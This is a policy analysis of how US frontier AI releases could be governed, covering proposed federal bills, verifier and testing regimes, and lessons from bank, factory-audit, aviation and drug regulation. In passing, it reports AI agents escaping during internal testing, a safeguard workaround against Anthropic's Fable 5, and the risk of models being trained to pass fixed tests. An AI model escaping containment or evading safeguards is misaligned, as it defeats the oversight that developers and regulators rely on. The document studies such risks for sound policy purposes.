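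*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for a federal law from Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes the stronger claim that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The White House has denied that it approves releases. Both descriptions could be partly right if officials never formally refuse permission but companies know what happened to Anthropic. Five Democratic senators have asked the administration what criteria it uses and why it restricted Anthropic's models.

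Courts can also turn voluntary promises into obligations. California's suit against OpenAI relies partly on the company's public assurances about its testing. A company that advertised its membership of the White House accord but never hired an auditor might face a similar claim of misleading the public. Industry practice can also become a legal standard. Once all the leading developers use outside auditors, a judge deciding whether another company was careless might ask why it had none.

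Informal compulsion can be fast, and in an emergency speed may matter more than procedure. But a company under this kind of pressure doesn't know what standard it has to meet, and it may have no formal decision to appeal. The public can't tell whether officials stopped a dangerous model or did a competitor a favor.

### Federal disclosure with licensed verifiers

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Its disclosure rules closely follow the state laws, except that developers would report critical safety incidents to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, within 15 days. The draft defines those incidents more broadly than California does. Any loss of control over a model would count, even if nobody got hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had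 to report the Hugging Face attack.

Beyond disclosure, the draft would also require a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to use a Center-licensed "independent verification organization" every six months. The verifier would check whether the company followed its framework, as an Illinois auditor will, and judge whether the framework was adequate. The company would still decide whether to release a model.

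In exchange, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. They could still apply general laws and regulate what happens once a developer deploys a model. The federal disclosure and verification duties would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Companies would have a year to publish their first framework and hire their first verifier, so those parts of the federal system might operate for only two years. The preemption clause has no such delay, so there could be a year when neither state nor federal rules required a framework.

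The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan then turned the draft's section on frontier AI into a separate bill, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports. They introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9925, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

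That bill, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), fixes several weaknesses in the state laws. It defines a large developer partly by spending, so a start-up with modest sales would qualify if it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. Each day of a violation would carry a separate penalty of up to $1 million. If the company with the pathogen filter promised a 99 percent filter but ran the model with a 97 percent one for 100 days, it could owe $100 million, compared with $3 million for a first violation in all three states. The US Attorney General could also ask a court to make the company follow its framework, which might mean withdrawing the model until the filter improved.

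The company also could not escape so easily by rewriting its framework, because an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for all frameworks. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed verifier to assess whether their safeguards were adequate, including for models they used internally. Smaller companies above the $1 billion spending threshold would need only a yearly compliance audit.

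The bill provides a legal test of acceptable risk, which the state laws lack. A model's safeguards are adequate if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Read literally, this test is quite permissive. A model that would bring $50 billion in benefits would pass even with a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, because the expected loss would be $10 billion. A verifier would also have to estimate both the benefits and the expected loss, and a company will usually have much better evidence of a model's commercial value than anyone has of the probability of a catastrophe.

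If the verifier decided that 97 percent was inadequate, it would send its report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company could not soften it first. The company would have 14 days to explain its response, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether that response was adequate. But no clause directly requires the company to accept the verifier's recommendations. Whether it had to act would depend largely on the Under Secretary's regulations, which must cover when corrective action becomes mandatory.

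Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports this design because verifiers can update their methods as the technology changes. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, he contrasts it with writing detailed technical standards into law. The flexibility is valuable, but the design needs competent verifiers who are willing to criticize their clients. The duty to hire a verifier would start only after the department had licensed one with enough capacity, so it would never start if no suitable organization applied.

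The verifier's incentives would be mixed too. The company would choose its verifier. The department would have to revoke a verifier's license if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the company had ignored its advice. But victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. ARI argues that verifiers should have no such protection once public safety depends on their work.

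The department could also raise the computing and spending thresholds but not lower them. As training gets cheaper, dangerous models could fall below the thresholds, and only Congress could bring them back under the law.

### Compulsory government testing

A law could instead require companies to let the government test their models. S. 2938, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would create a program in the Department of Energy to assess and monitor AI systems. Developers would have to hand over code and model weights on request. A developer could not deploy an advanced system without taking part in the program, and would owe at least $1 million a day if it did. Taking part would satisfy the requirement, whatever the tests found.

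In September the two senators asked congressional leaders for a vote, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson had already signaled that the House would not act on AI before the November election. A separate Senate bill for an AI Safety Board, which included a 45-day window for testing before release, also failed to advance when senators blocked it on September 29, the day Trump signed the accord.

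Compulsory access would mainly stop a company from keeping its most worrying model away from outside testers. If officials discovered that a model could break into power grids, they could warn the company and the grid operators, but without the power to block the model's release, they would have to rely on the company's judgment or some other law.

Britain's AI Security Institute still depends on developers to volunteer access to the leading American models it tests. In its 2024 manifesto, the governing Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. None were in force by the summer of 2026, and the government has resisted making tests compulsory. Companies may share more with a partner than with a regulator, and so far the leading developers have kept cooperating. But a developer that stopped would face no legal penalty, and it would have most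 reason to stop when it expected a bad result.

### Government standards and examiners

Under the blueprint from ARI, the government would set the safety standard and check compliance itself. It would cover companies that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would need a framework that met federal minimum standards for five kinds of risk:

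- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats;
- cyberattack;
- automated AI research;
- harmful manipulation;
- autonomy, including loss of control.

The regulator would review the standards on a fixed schedule and could never lower the level of protection, which would prevent the kind of weakening that Zhu found in companies' own frameworks. If one company showed that a stronger safeguard was practical, the regulator could require it of every company at the next review.

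Government teams would test the models, and a separate team would examine each company's practices, much as the Federal Reserve continuously supervises the largest banks. Private verifiers would join in only after the government had certified that enough competent ones existed:

1. At first, the government conducts every examination.
2. For each kind of risk, the company then also chooses one accredited verifier, which works alongside the government.
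3. Eventually two verifiers handle each kind of risk, one chosen by the company and one assigned by the government. The government still conducts a share of the examinations.

The government would always decide for itself whether a framework was adequate. Companies would pay verifiers through a fund that the regulator controlled, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. These rules address the conflict of interest more directly than the FRONTIER Act does, although that bill allows for regulations on the subject.

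The blueprint would require a much larger government staff. ARI recommends special hiring powers and expects that officials could keep up with the technology but might struggle with the volume of work. The European AI Office's staff shortage suggests that this concern is realistic. The blueprint would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, and states could set stricter rules in the meantime.

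A company would not need a certificate before each release, but its framework would have to specify when development or deployment must stop. ARI suggests a halt during any dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate. If officials doubted the 97 percent filter, the company would have to wait, which comes close to pre-clearance for disputed models.

### Powers to block

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary would first have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as one that is "present or impending". An order could apply to a whole model or only to certain users or functions, and would normally extend to modified versions and to later models trained substantially on the model's outputs. A company that disobeyed could owe $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully broke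 the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

Verifiers would help the Secretary find such cases, because they would have 72 hours to report any imminent catastrophic risk they discovered. These reports would be useful during internal testing, when OpenAI's agents escaped, because the Secretary's emergency power covers models that no customer has used. However, if a verifier concluded that a company's safeguards were too weak but could not show that a catastrophe was imminent, the Secretary could not use that power.

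The bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue if officials tried to do so any other way. This provision clearly responds to the kind of improvised control that officials exercised in June. It might not prevent a repeat, because an administration could cite another reason for acting, such as keeping technology from foreign users.

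Senate negotiators have discussed a similar power. Their draft would create a duty of care requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had not agreed on how strong the power should be or who should run the tests. The talks had stalled by September 29, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said the committee could not take up a bill until after the election.

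The companies disagree about how much power officials should have. Gao reports that Google wants an industry-backed body, under federal oversight, to verify voluntary audits. OpenAI wants one national law to replace the state ones, and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, hopes that similar state laws will first create a de facto standard for Congress to adopt. Anthropic supports compulsory testing and a power to block, and opposes overriding state laws unless the federal replacement is at least as strong. The power that Amodei proposed in June would let officials act sooner than the FRONTIER Act would, because they would have to show only that a model had failed a test, which is much easier than showing that a catastrophe is impending.

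California may act before Congress does. Bauer-Kahan's A.B. 1, introduced on December 7, would let a state office suspend a model, so it belongs with the powers to block. S.B. 27 would instead limit AI research, which could slow development even if no particular model had failed a test.

Federal law could preempt either bill. The draft Great American AI Act would bar state laws aimed at model development, probably including the research limit and the power to suspend training. The FRONTIER Act would instead bar new state duties on disclosure, auditing and incident reporting. California might keep the power to suspend a dangerous model, since that is not one of these duties, but companies would surely argue that the state could not use it without first testing or auditing the model.

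The table compares the federal proposals, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who decides on release | If the company refuses | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Developer, with an outside auditor | Developer | No penalty | Signed September 29; auditors due by December 31 |
| June executive order | Government, for hacking ability | Developer, formally | No penalty under the order, but officials have used other powers | Framework finished in August; text unpublished in October |
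| Great American AI Act draft | Developer, with a licensed verifier | Developer | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Sponsors moved its frontier AI section into the FRONTIER Act |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Federal program | Developer, if it takes part | No right to deploy; at least $1 million a day | Sponsors requested a vote in September |
| FRONTIER Act | Developer, with a licensed verifier for the largest | Developer, unless the Commerce Secretary intervenes | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Referred to two House committees on July 23 |
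| Senate negotiators' draft | Still in dispute | Developer, unless the government intervenes | Not public | Talks stalled by September 29 |
| ARI blueprint | Government, later with accredited verifiers | Developer, within federal standards | Penalties or a halt | Proposal only |

### Who has to prove what

Pre-clearance requires a company to show that its model is safe enough, while a power to block requires officials to show that it is too dangerous. The two systems should lead to the same decision when the evidence is clear, but they lead to different decisions when it is unclear, as it often is with frontier models.

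For example, OpenAI's early tests could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had "Critical" hacking ability. An approval agency could have refused permission for that reason alone until it had better evidence. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have needed to find a present or impending catastrophic risk, and a test that failed to rule out a dangerous ability would probably not have been enough.

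A government with the power to block a model also needs evidence from compulsory testing, incident reports or protected whistleblowers. Otherwise it has to prove a danger that only the company can see.

The burden can also shift during a case. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue a provisional order after a preliminary determination. The company would normally get a chance to respond and fix the problem first. It would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order, but a hearing officer from the Secretary's own department could preside.

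A provisional order would last at most 45 days, during which the company could bring only a constitutional challenge in court. Officials could therefore keep a model offline for more than twice as long as the 18-day outage in June before the company could bring an ordinary lawsuit. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding. The company could challenge a final order in court in Washington, but it would have to show that the order was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, which is much harder than showing that the evidence was weak.

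ARI would put more of the burden on the government. An emergency order would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it. Officials would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and the order would also lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. This would protect companies better against political abuse, but officials would have to assemble a technical case in three days, possibly about a model they had only just started to examine.

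A legislature could require a company to run specified tests and let officials block any model that failed. The company would have to produce the evidence, but it could still release the model if the results were inconclusive. If the law instead required a pass before release, an inconclusive result would keep the model off the market. This requirement would be a form of pre-clearance, even if a private verifier ran the tests and no official signed a license.

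## What happened in other industries that let firms test their own products?

Banks, factories, aircraft makers and drug companies have tested their own products, or paid someone else to do it, under rules that relied on the results. Researchers have measured the effects best among German banks and Indian factories, where reports to regulators understated the risk. Government approval did not always solve the problem. German supervisors had approved the banks' methods, and American regulators had certified the Boeing 737 MAX before two of the planes crashed.

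Company testing and government approval can also coexist. Aircraft makers and drug companies run most of the tests on their own products, but they can't sell a product until a government agency approves it.

| Case | Who tests | Who checks | What the state decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| German banks | Bank, with its own statistical models | Supervisor | Whether the bank may use each model |
| Factories in Gujarat, India | Auditor whom the factory hires | Pollution regulator, mostly as a formality | Whether to penalize a violation |
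| Boeing | Boeing | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), partly through Boeing employees | Whether the design may fly |
| American medicines | Drug company | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Whether the company may sell the drug |

### Banks that estimated their own risks

A bank must fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses without failing. In 2007 the international rules known as Basel II let banks use their own risk estimates to calculate how much capital they needed. The main estimate was the probability that a borrower would default within a year. A lower estimate meant the bank needed less capital. Supervisors had to approve each risk model first, and the bank had to show it had used the model internally for at least three years.

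*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) covers 1,603 German banks, 45 of which adopted the new method. These banks moved their loans over in stages as supervisors approved their models, so for several years each bank's estimates affected its capital requirement for some loans but not yet for others. Many firms had loans of both kinds, each from a different bank. Since these banks were all judging the same firm's chance of default, their estimates should have been similar.

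In fact, for the same firm in the same year, the estimates were 22 to 29 percent lower when they affected the capital requirement. The averages for the 45 banks from 2008 to 2012 show the same bias:

| | Estimate affected capital | Estimate did not yet affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly loan records | 237,985 | 59,000 |
| Estimated default rate | 1.76% | 2.62% |
| Actual default rate | 2.59% | 2.17% |
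| Interest rate (smaller sample) | 8.76% | 7.92% |

The banks slightly overestimated defaults when nothing depended on their estimates, but when the estimates affected how much capital they had to hold, defaults were almost 50 percent more common than they had predicted. If the rules had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76 percent.

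The banks seem to have known about the extra risk, because they charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer. The bias was also larger where banks had more to gain from it. It was greatest among the loans with the lowest estimates, where a small reduction saved the most capital. In that group, banks predicted that 0.06 percent of loans would default, and 0.53 percent did. Banks with less capital to spare also gave lower estimates for the same firms.

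Behn and colleagues consider innocent explanations and do not accuse the banks of fraud. Each bank may have won the customers its own model happened to overrate, because it would have offered them the best terms. They can't exclude this, but it fits poorly with the higher interest rates. Rigid rules might also have stopped banks from correcting bad models, but the gap between capital requirements and actual losses was larger where banks had more discretion.

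Supervisors missed the bias partly because they examined one model at a time and could not see the interest rates. The understatement also came mainly from new loans, and supervisors would probably have noticed if banks had suddenly lowered their estimates for existing customers. Behn and colleagues expect that models built by supervisors would have had less downward bias, but doubt that this would have solved the problem, because banks would have changed their lending to exploit whatever the models missed. They favor simpler rules that leave banks less discretion. An AI regulator could have the same difficulty with a fixed test, since developers could train their models to pass it.

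Supervisors have since become stricter. *Severity over quantity. Drivers of supervisory capital add-ons in internal ratings-based models*, a European Central Bank working paper by Beyer and Kund, identified 267 inspections between 2014 and 2020 after which supervisors made a bank hold more capital until it fixed its model. The extra capital came to tens of billions of euros, while the central bank's formal sanctions over the same period totaled €44.3 million. Supervisors could therefore do much more by raising a bank's capital requirement than by fining it. American state attorneys general have no similar power to raise an AI developer's safety threshold.

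Beyer and Kund also note that many models do not understate risk. They add that the older studies use data from before Basel III, a set of rules that limits how much capital a bank can save by using its own models. The German results are therefore better evidence about the original incentive than about banks today.

An AI developer has a similar incentive if a lower risk rating would let it use cheaper safeguards or release a model sooner. But Behn and colleagues could measure the banks' bias only because every bank was estimating the same quantity and more than 7,000 of the loan records ended in default. AI developers define their own risk levels, and there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes to check their predictions against, so outsiders might be unable to calculate the error if a developer understated its risks as badly as the banks did.

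### Factories that hired their own auditors

Gujarat, a heavily industrialized Indian state, has required independent environmental audits of its more polluting factories since 1996. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and sends a report to the state regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees, had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

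In practice, factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors had probably skipped some of the measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly chose about half of 473 factories for it and left the rest under the old rules. The new system made four changes:

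- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning the factory, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Toward the end of the experiment, the colleges also checked a sample of factories under the old system. At these factories, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. According to UChicago Urban Labs, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a dangerous form of air pollution, when 59 percent did.

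The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 80 percent. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the factories in the new one. This suggests that they already knew how to measure pollution but had little reason to report it accurately under the old system.

The factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary between factories). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the heaviest penalties. The share of factories that met the legal limits barely changed, and the drop in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

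Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so they could not tell how much each one contributed. The auditors' pollution readings rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. But an auditor who expects to need the factory's business next year has a reason to be lenient despite random checks, so the changes may work much better together than separately.

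The team also tested whether more government inspections would help. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a project report on the same experiment, gives preliminary results. Inspections rose from about 1.4 to 3.1 per factory each year. Citations for violations more than doubled, but costly penalties such as closure did not increase significantly, and pollution did not fall significantly. The estimated reduction in pollution was about half that from the audit reform, so the inspections may have helped a little. More frequent inspections apparently have a limited effect if the factory doesn't expect serious consequences.

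Better audits were fairly cheap. Duflo and colleagues estimated that each factory's audits would cost about $400 more a year, plus $180 for the repeat measurements. They valued the lower pollution at more than $7,000 per factory, but consider the figure tentative because they lacked good local estimates of the damage pollution causes.

Illinois will let AI developers choose and pay their own auditors, as factories did under Gujarat's old system, but without Gujarat's three-year limit. Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a central fund and government-assigned verifiers, an arrangement much closer to Gujarat's new system.

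The comparison is weaker on accuracy. Gujarat's auditors used standard equipment to measure known pollutants against legal limits. If a second team got a very different reading a few days later, the auditor had probably made a mistake or lied. But two honest AI evaluators can disagree because one found a better way to bring out a model's abilities. An AI auditor's work would be easiest to check on narrower questions, such as whether a company ran the tests it had promised and reported all the results.

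Randomly assigning auditors may also work less well for AI. Gujarat had 42 auditing firms and hundreds of factories in the first year of the experiment. If there are only a handful of frontier developers and a few auditors able to assess them, each auditor will expect to work for the same companies again. Auditors who also sell those companies other services would have another reason to keep them happy.

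### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The FAA must approve every new airliner design, but it has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing selected and paid the employees who checked its own planes. This arrangement gave the FAA access to engineers who knew the aircraft well, but those engineers answered to both the FAA and the company.

The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with new software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

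*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, published by the House Transportation Committee's majority staff in September 2020, reported that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

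The FAA also knew too little about MCAS to notice gaps in what Boeing told it. Boeing had made MCAS considerably more powerful during development, but the information it gave the FAA did not fully reflect the change. In 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, concluded that the FAA did not know MCAS well enough to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. A regulator that delegates technical work can gradually lose the knowledge it needs to supervise that work.

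After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the worldwide fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It had the power to ground the plane but let it keep flying while Boeing revised the software. The second crash came about three months after the estimate. The power to block a product is useful only if officials are willing to use it, and they may hesitate, even with an alarming forecast, when the product is already in use around the world.

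Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law requires manufacturers to disclose more information about safety-critical systems and gives the FAA power to approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf. It also bars the FAA from delegating decisions about certain critical features until the agency has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond. The law left delegation in place; ending it would have required the FAA to hire many more engineers.

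*Certified Safe*, which proposes an AI approval system based on the FAA's, cites only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. The FAA had certified the MAX, but that figure omits its two crashes because they involved foreign airlines flying abroad. It also predates the collision near Washington in January 2025 that killed 67 people. Flying is still very safe, but the American record alone makes the FAA's approval process look better than it is.

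An AI agency would probably depend on developers' experts even more than the FAA depends on Boeing's, since few people in government have built a frontier model. It would also lack several advantages that aviation regulators have. Engineers can list many of the ways a sensor or engine might fail and test each one. Investigators can often recover a plane's flight recorders after a crash and identify the cause. A fault in one plane is a warning about others of the same type, and regulators can ground them all. An AI developer, however, may change a model every few weeks, and no order can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

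### Medicines and the cost of waiting

American drug companies once decided for themselves whether a new medicine was safe enough to sell. *Certified Safe* recounts how the drug company S.E. Massengill released a liquid form of the strep throat drug sulfanilamide in 1937. Its laboratory had checked the flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not whether the mixture was toxic. The mixture contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died.

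In 1938, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The FDA had something close to a power to block, because a company could sell the drug if the agency did not object within 60 days. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress required companies to prove that their drugs worked and to wait for the FDA's approval. Drug regulation therefore moved from self-assessment to a power to block and then to pre-clearance, each time after a disaster.

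Drug companies still run their own clinical trials. Carpenter and Ezell explain that the FDA can follow the trials as they happen and then examine a huge file of results before deciding. The agency usually demands stronger evidence than companies would require of themselves, so they do more testing. They also have a reason to behave well, since much of their profit comes from new drugs that will need the same agency's approval.

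This influence weakens after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. The drugs' makers had committed to 85 follow-up studies, but five years later they had fulfilled only 26 of these commitments. An AI agency that approved a model in return for promises of later testing could have the same problem, so it should probably require the most important tests before approval.

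Requiring evidence before sale also delays useful drugs, and economists have argued for decades about how much harm this does. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of new drugs reaching the American market fell by more than half after the 1962 law. He concluded that patients lost much more from missing or delayed drugs than they gained from avoiding ineffective ones.

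Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and that other countries also had fewer new drugs. Counting drugs can also be misleading, because a minor variation counts as much as a major breakthrough. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) compared the United States with Britain, where the rules were less strict, to estimate the law's effect separately from the wider decline. It found that the number of new drugs for a given amount of research spending fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but only about threefold in Britain. American regulation therefore probably caused part of the decline, though a comparison of two countries can't establish exactly how much.

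A 1992 law charged drug companies fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers and decide faster. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that patients lost at most about 56,000 years to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. Much of the earlier delay therefore came from a shortage of staff, and the FDA could reduce it without giving up its power to refuse a drug.

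However, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* that drugs approved shortly before a review deadline were more likely to cause safety problems later. Some reviewers may have hurried to finish in time.

An agency can err by approving a product it should have refused or by refusing one it should have approved. Patients harmed by a bad drug can often be identified, and they or their families can complain. People who would have benefited from a drug the FDA refused may never know about it. Officials who want to avoid blame therefore have a reason to be too cautious.

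In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) weighed the harm of approving a drug that doesn't work against the harm of rejecting one that does. In the usual trial, a drug that doesn't work has a 2.5 percent chance of passing. They calculated that the FDA should accept a chance of about 24 to 28 percent for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few good treatments. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best figure was 1.2 to 1.5 percent. Because the right balance depends on how much harm each mistake would do, a single standard can be too strict for one product and too lenient for another.

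The numbers don't carry over to AI. Researchers can count how many patients a disease kills and how many a treatment saves, and the drug stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy. The benefits lost by delaying an AI model are harder to estimate, since it might have sped up medical research or only helped people write slightly better emails. People can also usually keep using the previous model while they wait. A bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, but a dangerous AI model could harm millions who never used it. That wider harm would justify demanding stronger evidence for the few models that might help cause a catastrophe, while letting companies release most others without waiting for approval.

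## What evidence would distinguish the two positions?

Supporters of self-assessment expect developers to find most of the dangers in their own models, and disclosure to correct the rest. Supporters of intervention expect that governments will have to block or approve some releases, because developers will miss dangers or release models despite them. The most useful evidence would be how often a government reviewer stops a dangerous release that the developer would have allowed. Nobody has measured this yet, but results on related questions could arrive between 2027 and early 2029.

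### Predictions that could fail

| What to measure | Who could collect it, and by when | Result that favors self-assessment | Result that favors intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between developer and outside results on the same model | Federal or British testers, by the end of 2027 | Outsiders rarely find a serious danger that the developer missed | Developers repeatedly underrate models they had judged safe |
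| Share of serious incidents reported on time | California's Office of Emergency Services; first totals January 2027, a fuller picture in 2028 | The state already had reports of nearly all the incidents that outsiders discover | Victims and journalists keep finding incidents first |
| Direction of changes to frameworks | Independent researchers, by the end of 2027 | Companies mostly tighten their commitments, even when a rival loosens its own | Companies mostly loosen them, especially after a rival's release |
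| Findings of the first compulsory audits | Illinois Attorney General and readers of the published reports, by early 2029 | Few material deviations, which companies soon correct | Serious deviations recur, or companies rewrite the rules they broke |
| Effect of government testers on releases | The federal testing center or Congress, during 2027 | Testers find little, or developers fix what they find | Developers release models despite serious warnings |
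| Length of government reviews | The same bodies, during 2027 | Reviews take months and rarely change anything | Reviews take days or weeks and find real dangers |

The dates assume that Congress doesn't override the state laws before the Illinois audits begin.

Some of these results, such as continued loosening of frameworks, would support a common standard without supporting government control of releases. The effect of government testers is more directly relevant. If developers always fix the dangers that testers find, early access is enough. The government needs the power to block a release if developers ignore warnings, and it needs pre-clearance if its testers often can't finish before the release date.

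### Government reviews in the summer of 2026

A government review is hard to interpret without the test results, as one American case shows. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) describes the June request to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6 as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI had judged that Sol, the strongest version, was below its "Critical" cyber threshold. In tests on Firefox and Chrome, Sol found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one, according to Fortune (2026).

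Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation then tested the model while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model broadly on July 9. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after talking to officials, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

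The government therefore probably affected the release, as supporters of intervention would predict. But Altman's remark doesn't show whether any of the changes fixed a danger that OpenAI had missed. It's also unclear how much the review delayed the launch, because OpenAI had planned two more weeks of its own tests first.

The other case concerns Anthropic's Fable 5, which the government restricted three days after its release. Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the method exposed only routine defensive work. Fable 5 showed how to exploit a vulnerability only once, and every weaker model Anthropic tested could do the same. The government's account is much more serious. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other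 companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model.

If Anthropic is right, the 18-day suspension prevented very little, but if the government is right, officials closed a serious gap that Anthropic had missed. The suspension also led Anthropic to add a filter that blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time but flags harmless coding requests more often. CyberScoop expects the new restrictions to make Fable 5 harder to use for defending computer systems.

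Federal testers examined both the old and the new safeguards, so their results might settle the matter. But the administration declined to hand over key documents about even its testing framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

A more recent case favors self-assessment. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed a model on its own initiative because its filters against misuse were not good enough, and also limited its employees' use of it. Amodei said the company could wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

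Amodei also hoped that the delay would encourage other developers to support a wider halt, so their response will be useful evidence. If rivals release equally capable models in the meantime with weaker safeguards, Anthropic's delay will have protected the public from only one company's model. Amodei doesn't seem to think voluntary delays are enough, since he suggested that Congress let a federal center decide when developers must pause.

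### Why the absence of a catastrophe proves little

A long run of releases without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that self-assessment works. If each release independently has the same chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance that *n* releases all turn out safely is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Setting that expression equal to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record. This risk is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call it a 95 percent upper bound.

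After 60 safe releases, the bound is 3/60, or 5 percent per release. Few people would accept a 5 percent chance of catastrophe with each release, yet 60 safe releases can't confidently rule it out. If the true risk were 1 percent per release, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in 60 releases would be 55 percent. Lowering the bound to one in a thousand would take about 3,000 safe releases. The actual number of relevant releases may be lower than 60, since CSIS cited estimates in May 2026 that only about 18 models were above the European computing threshold. For 18 releases, the bound is about 15 percent.

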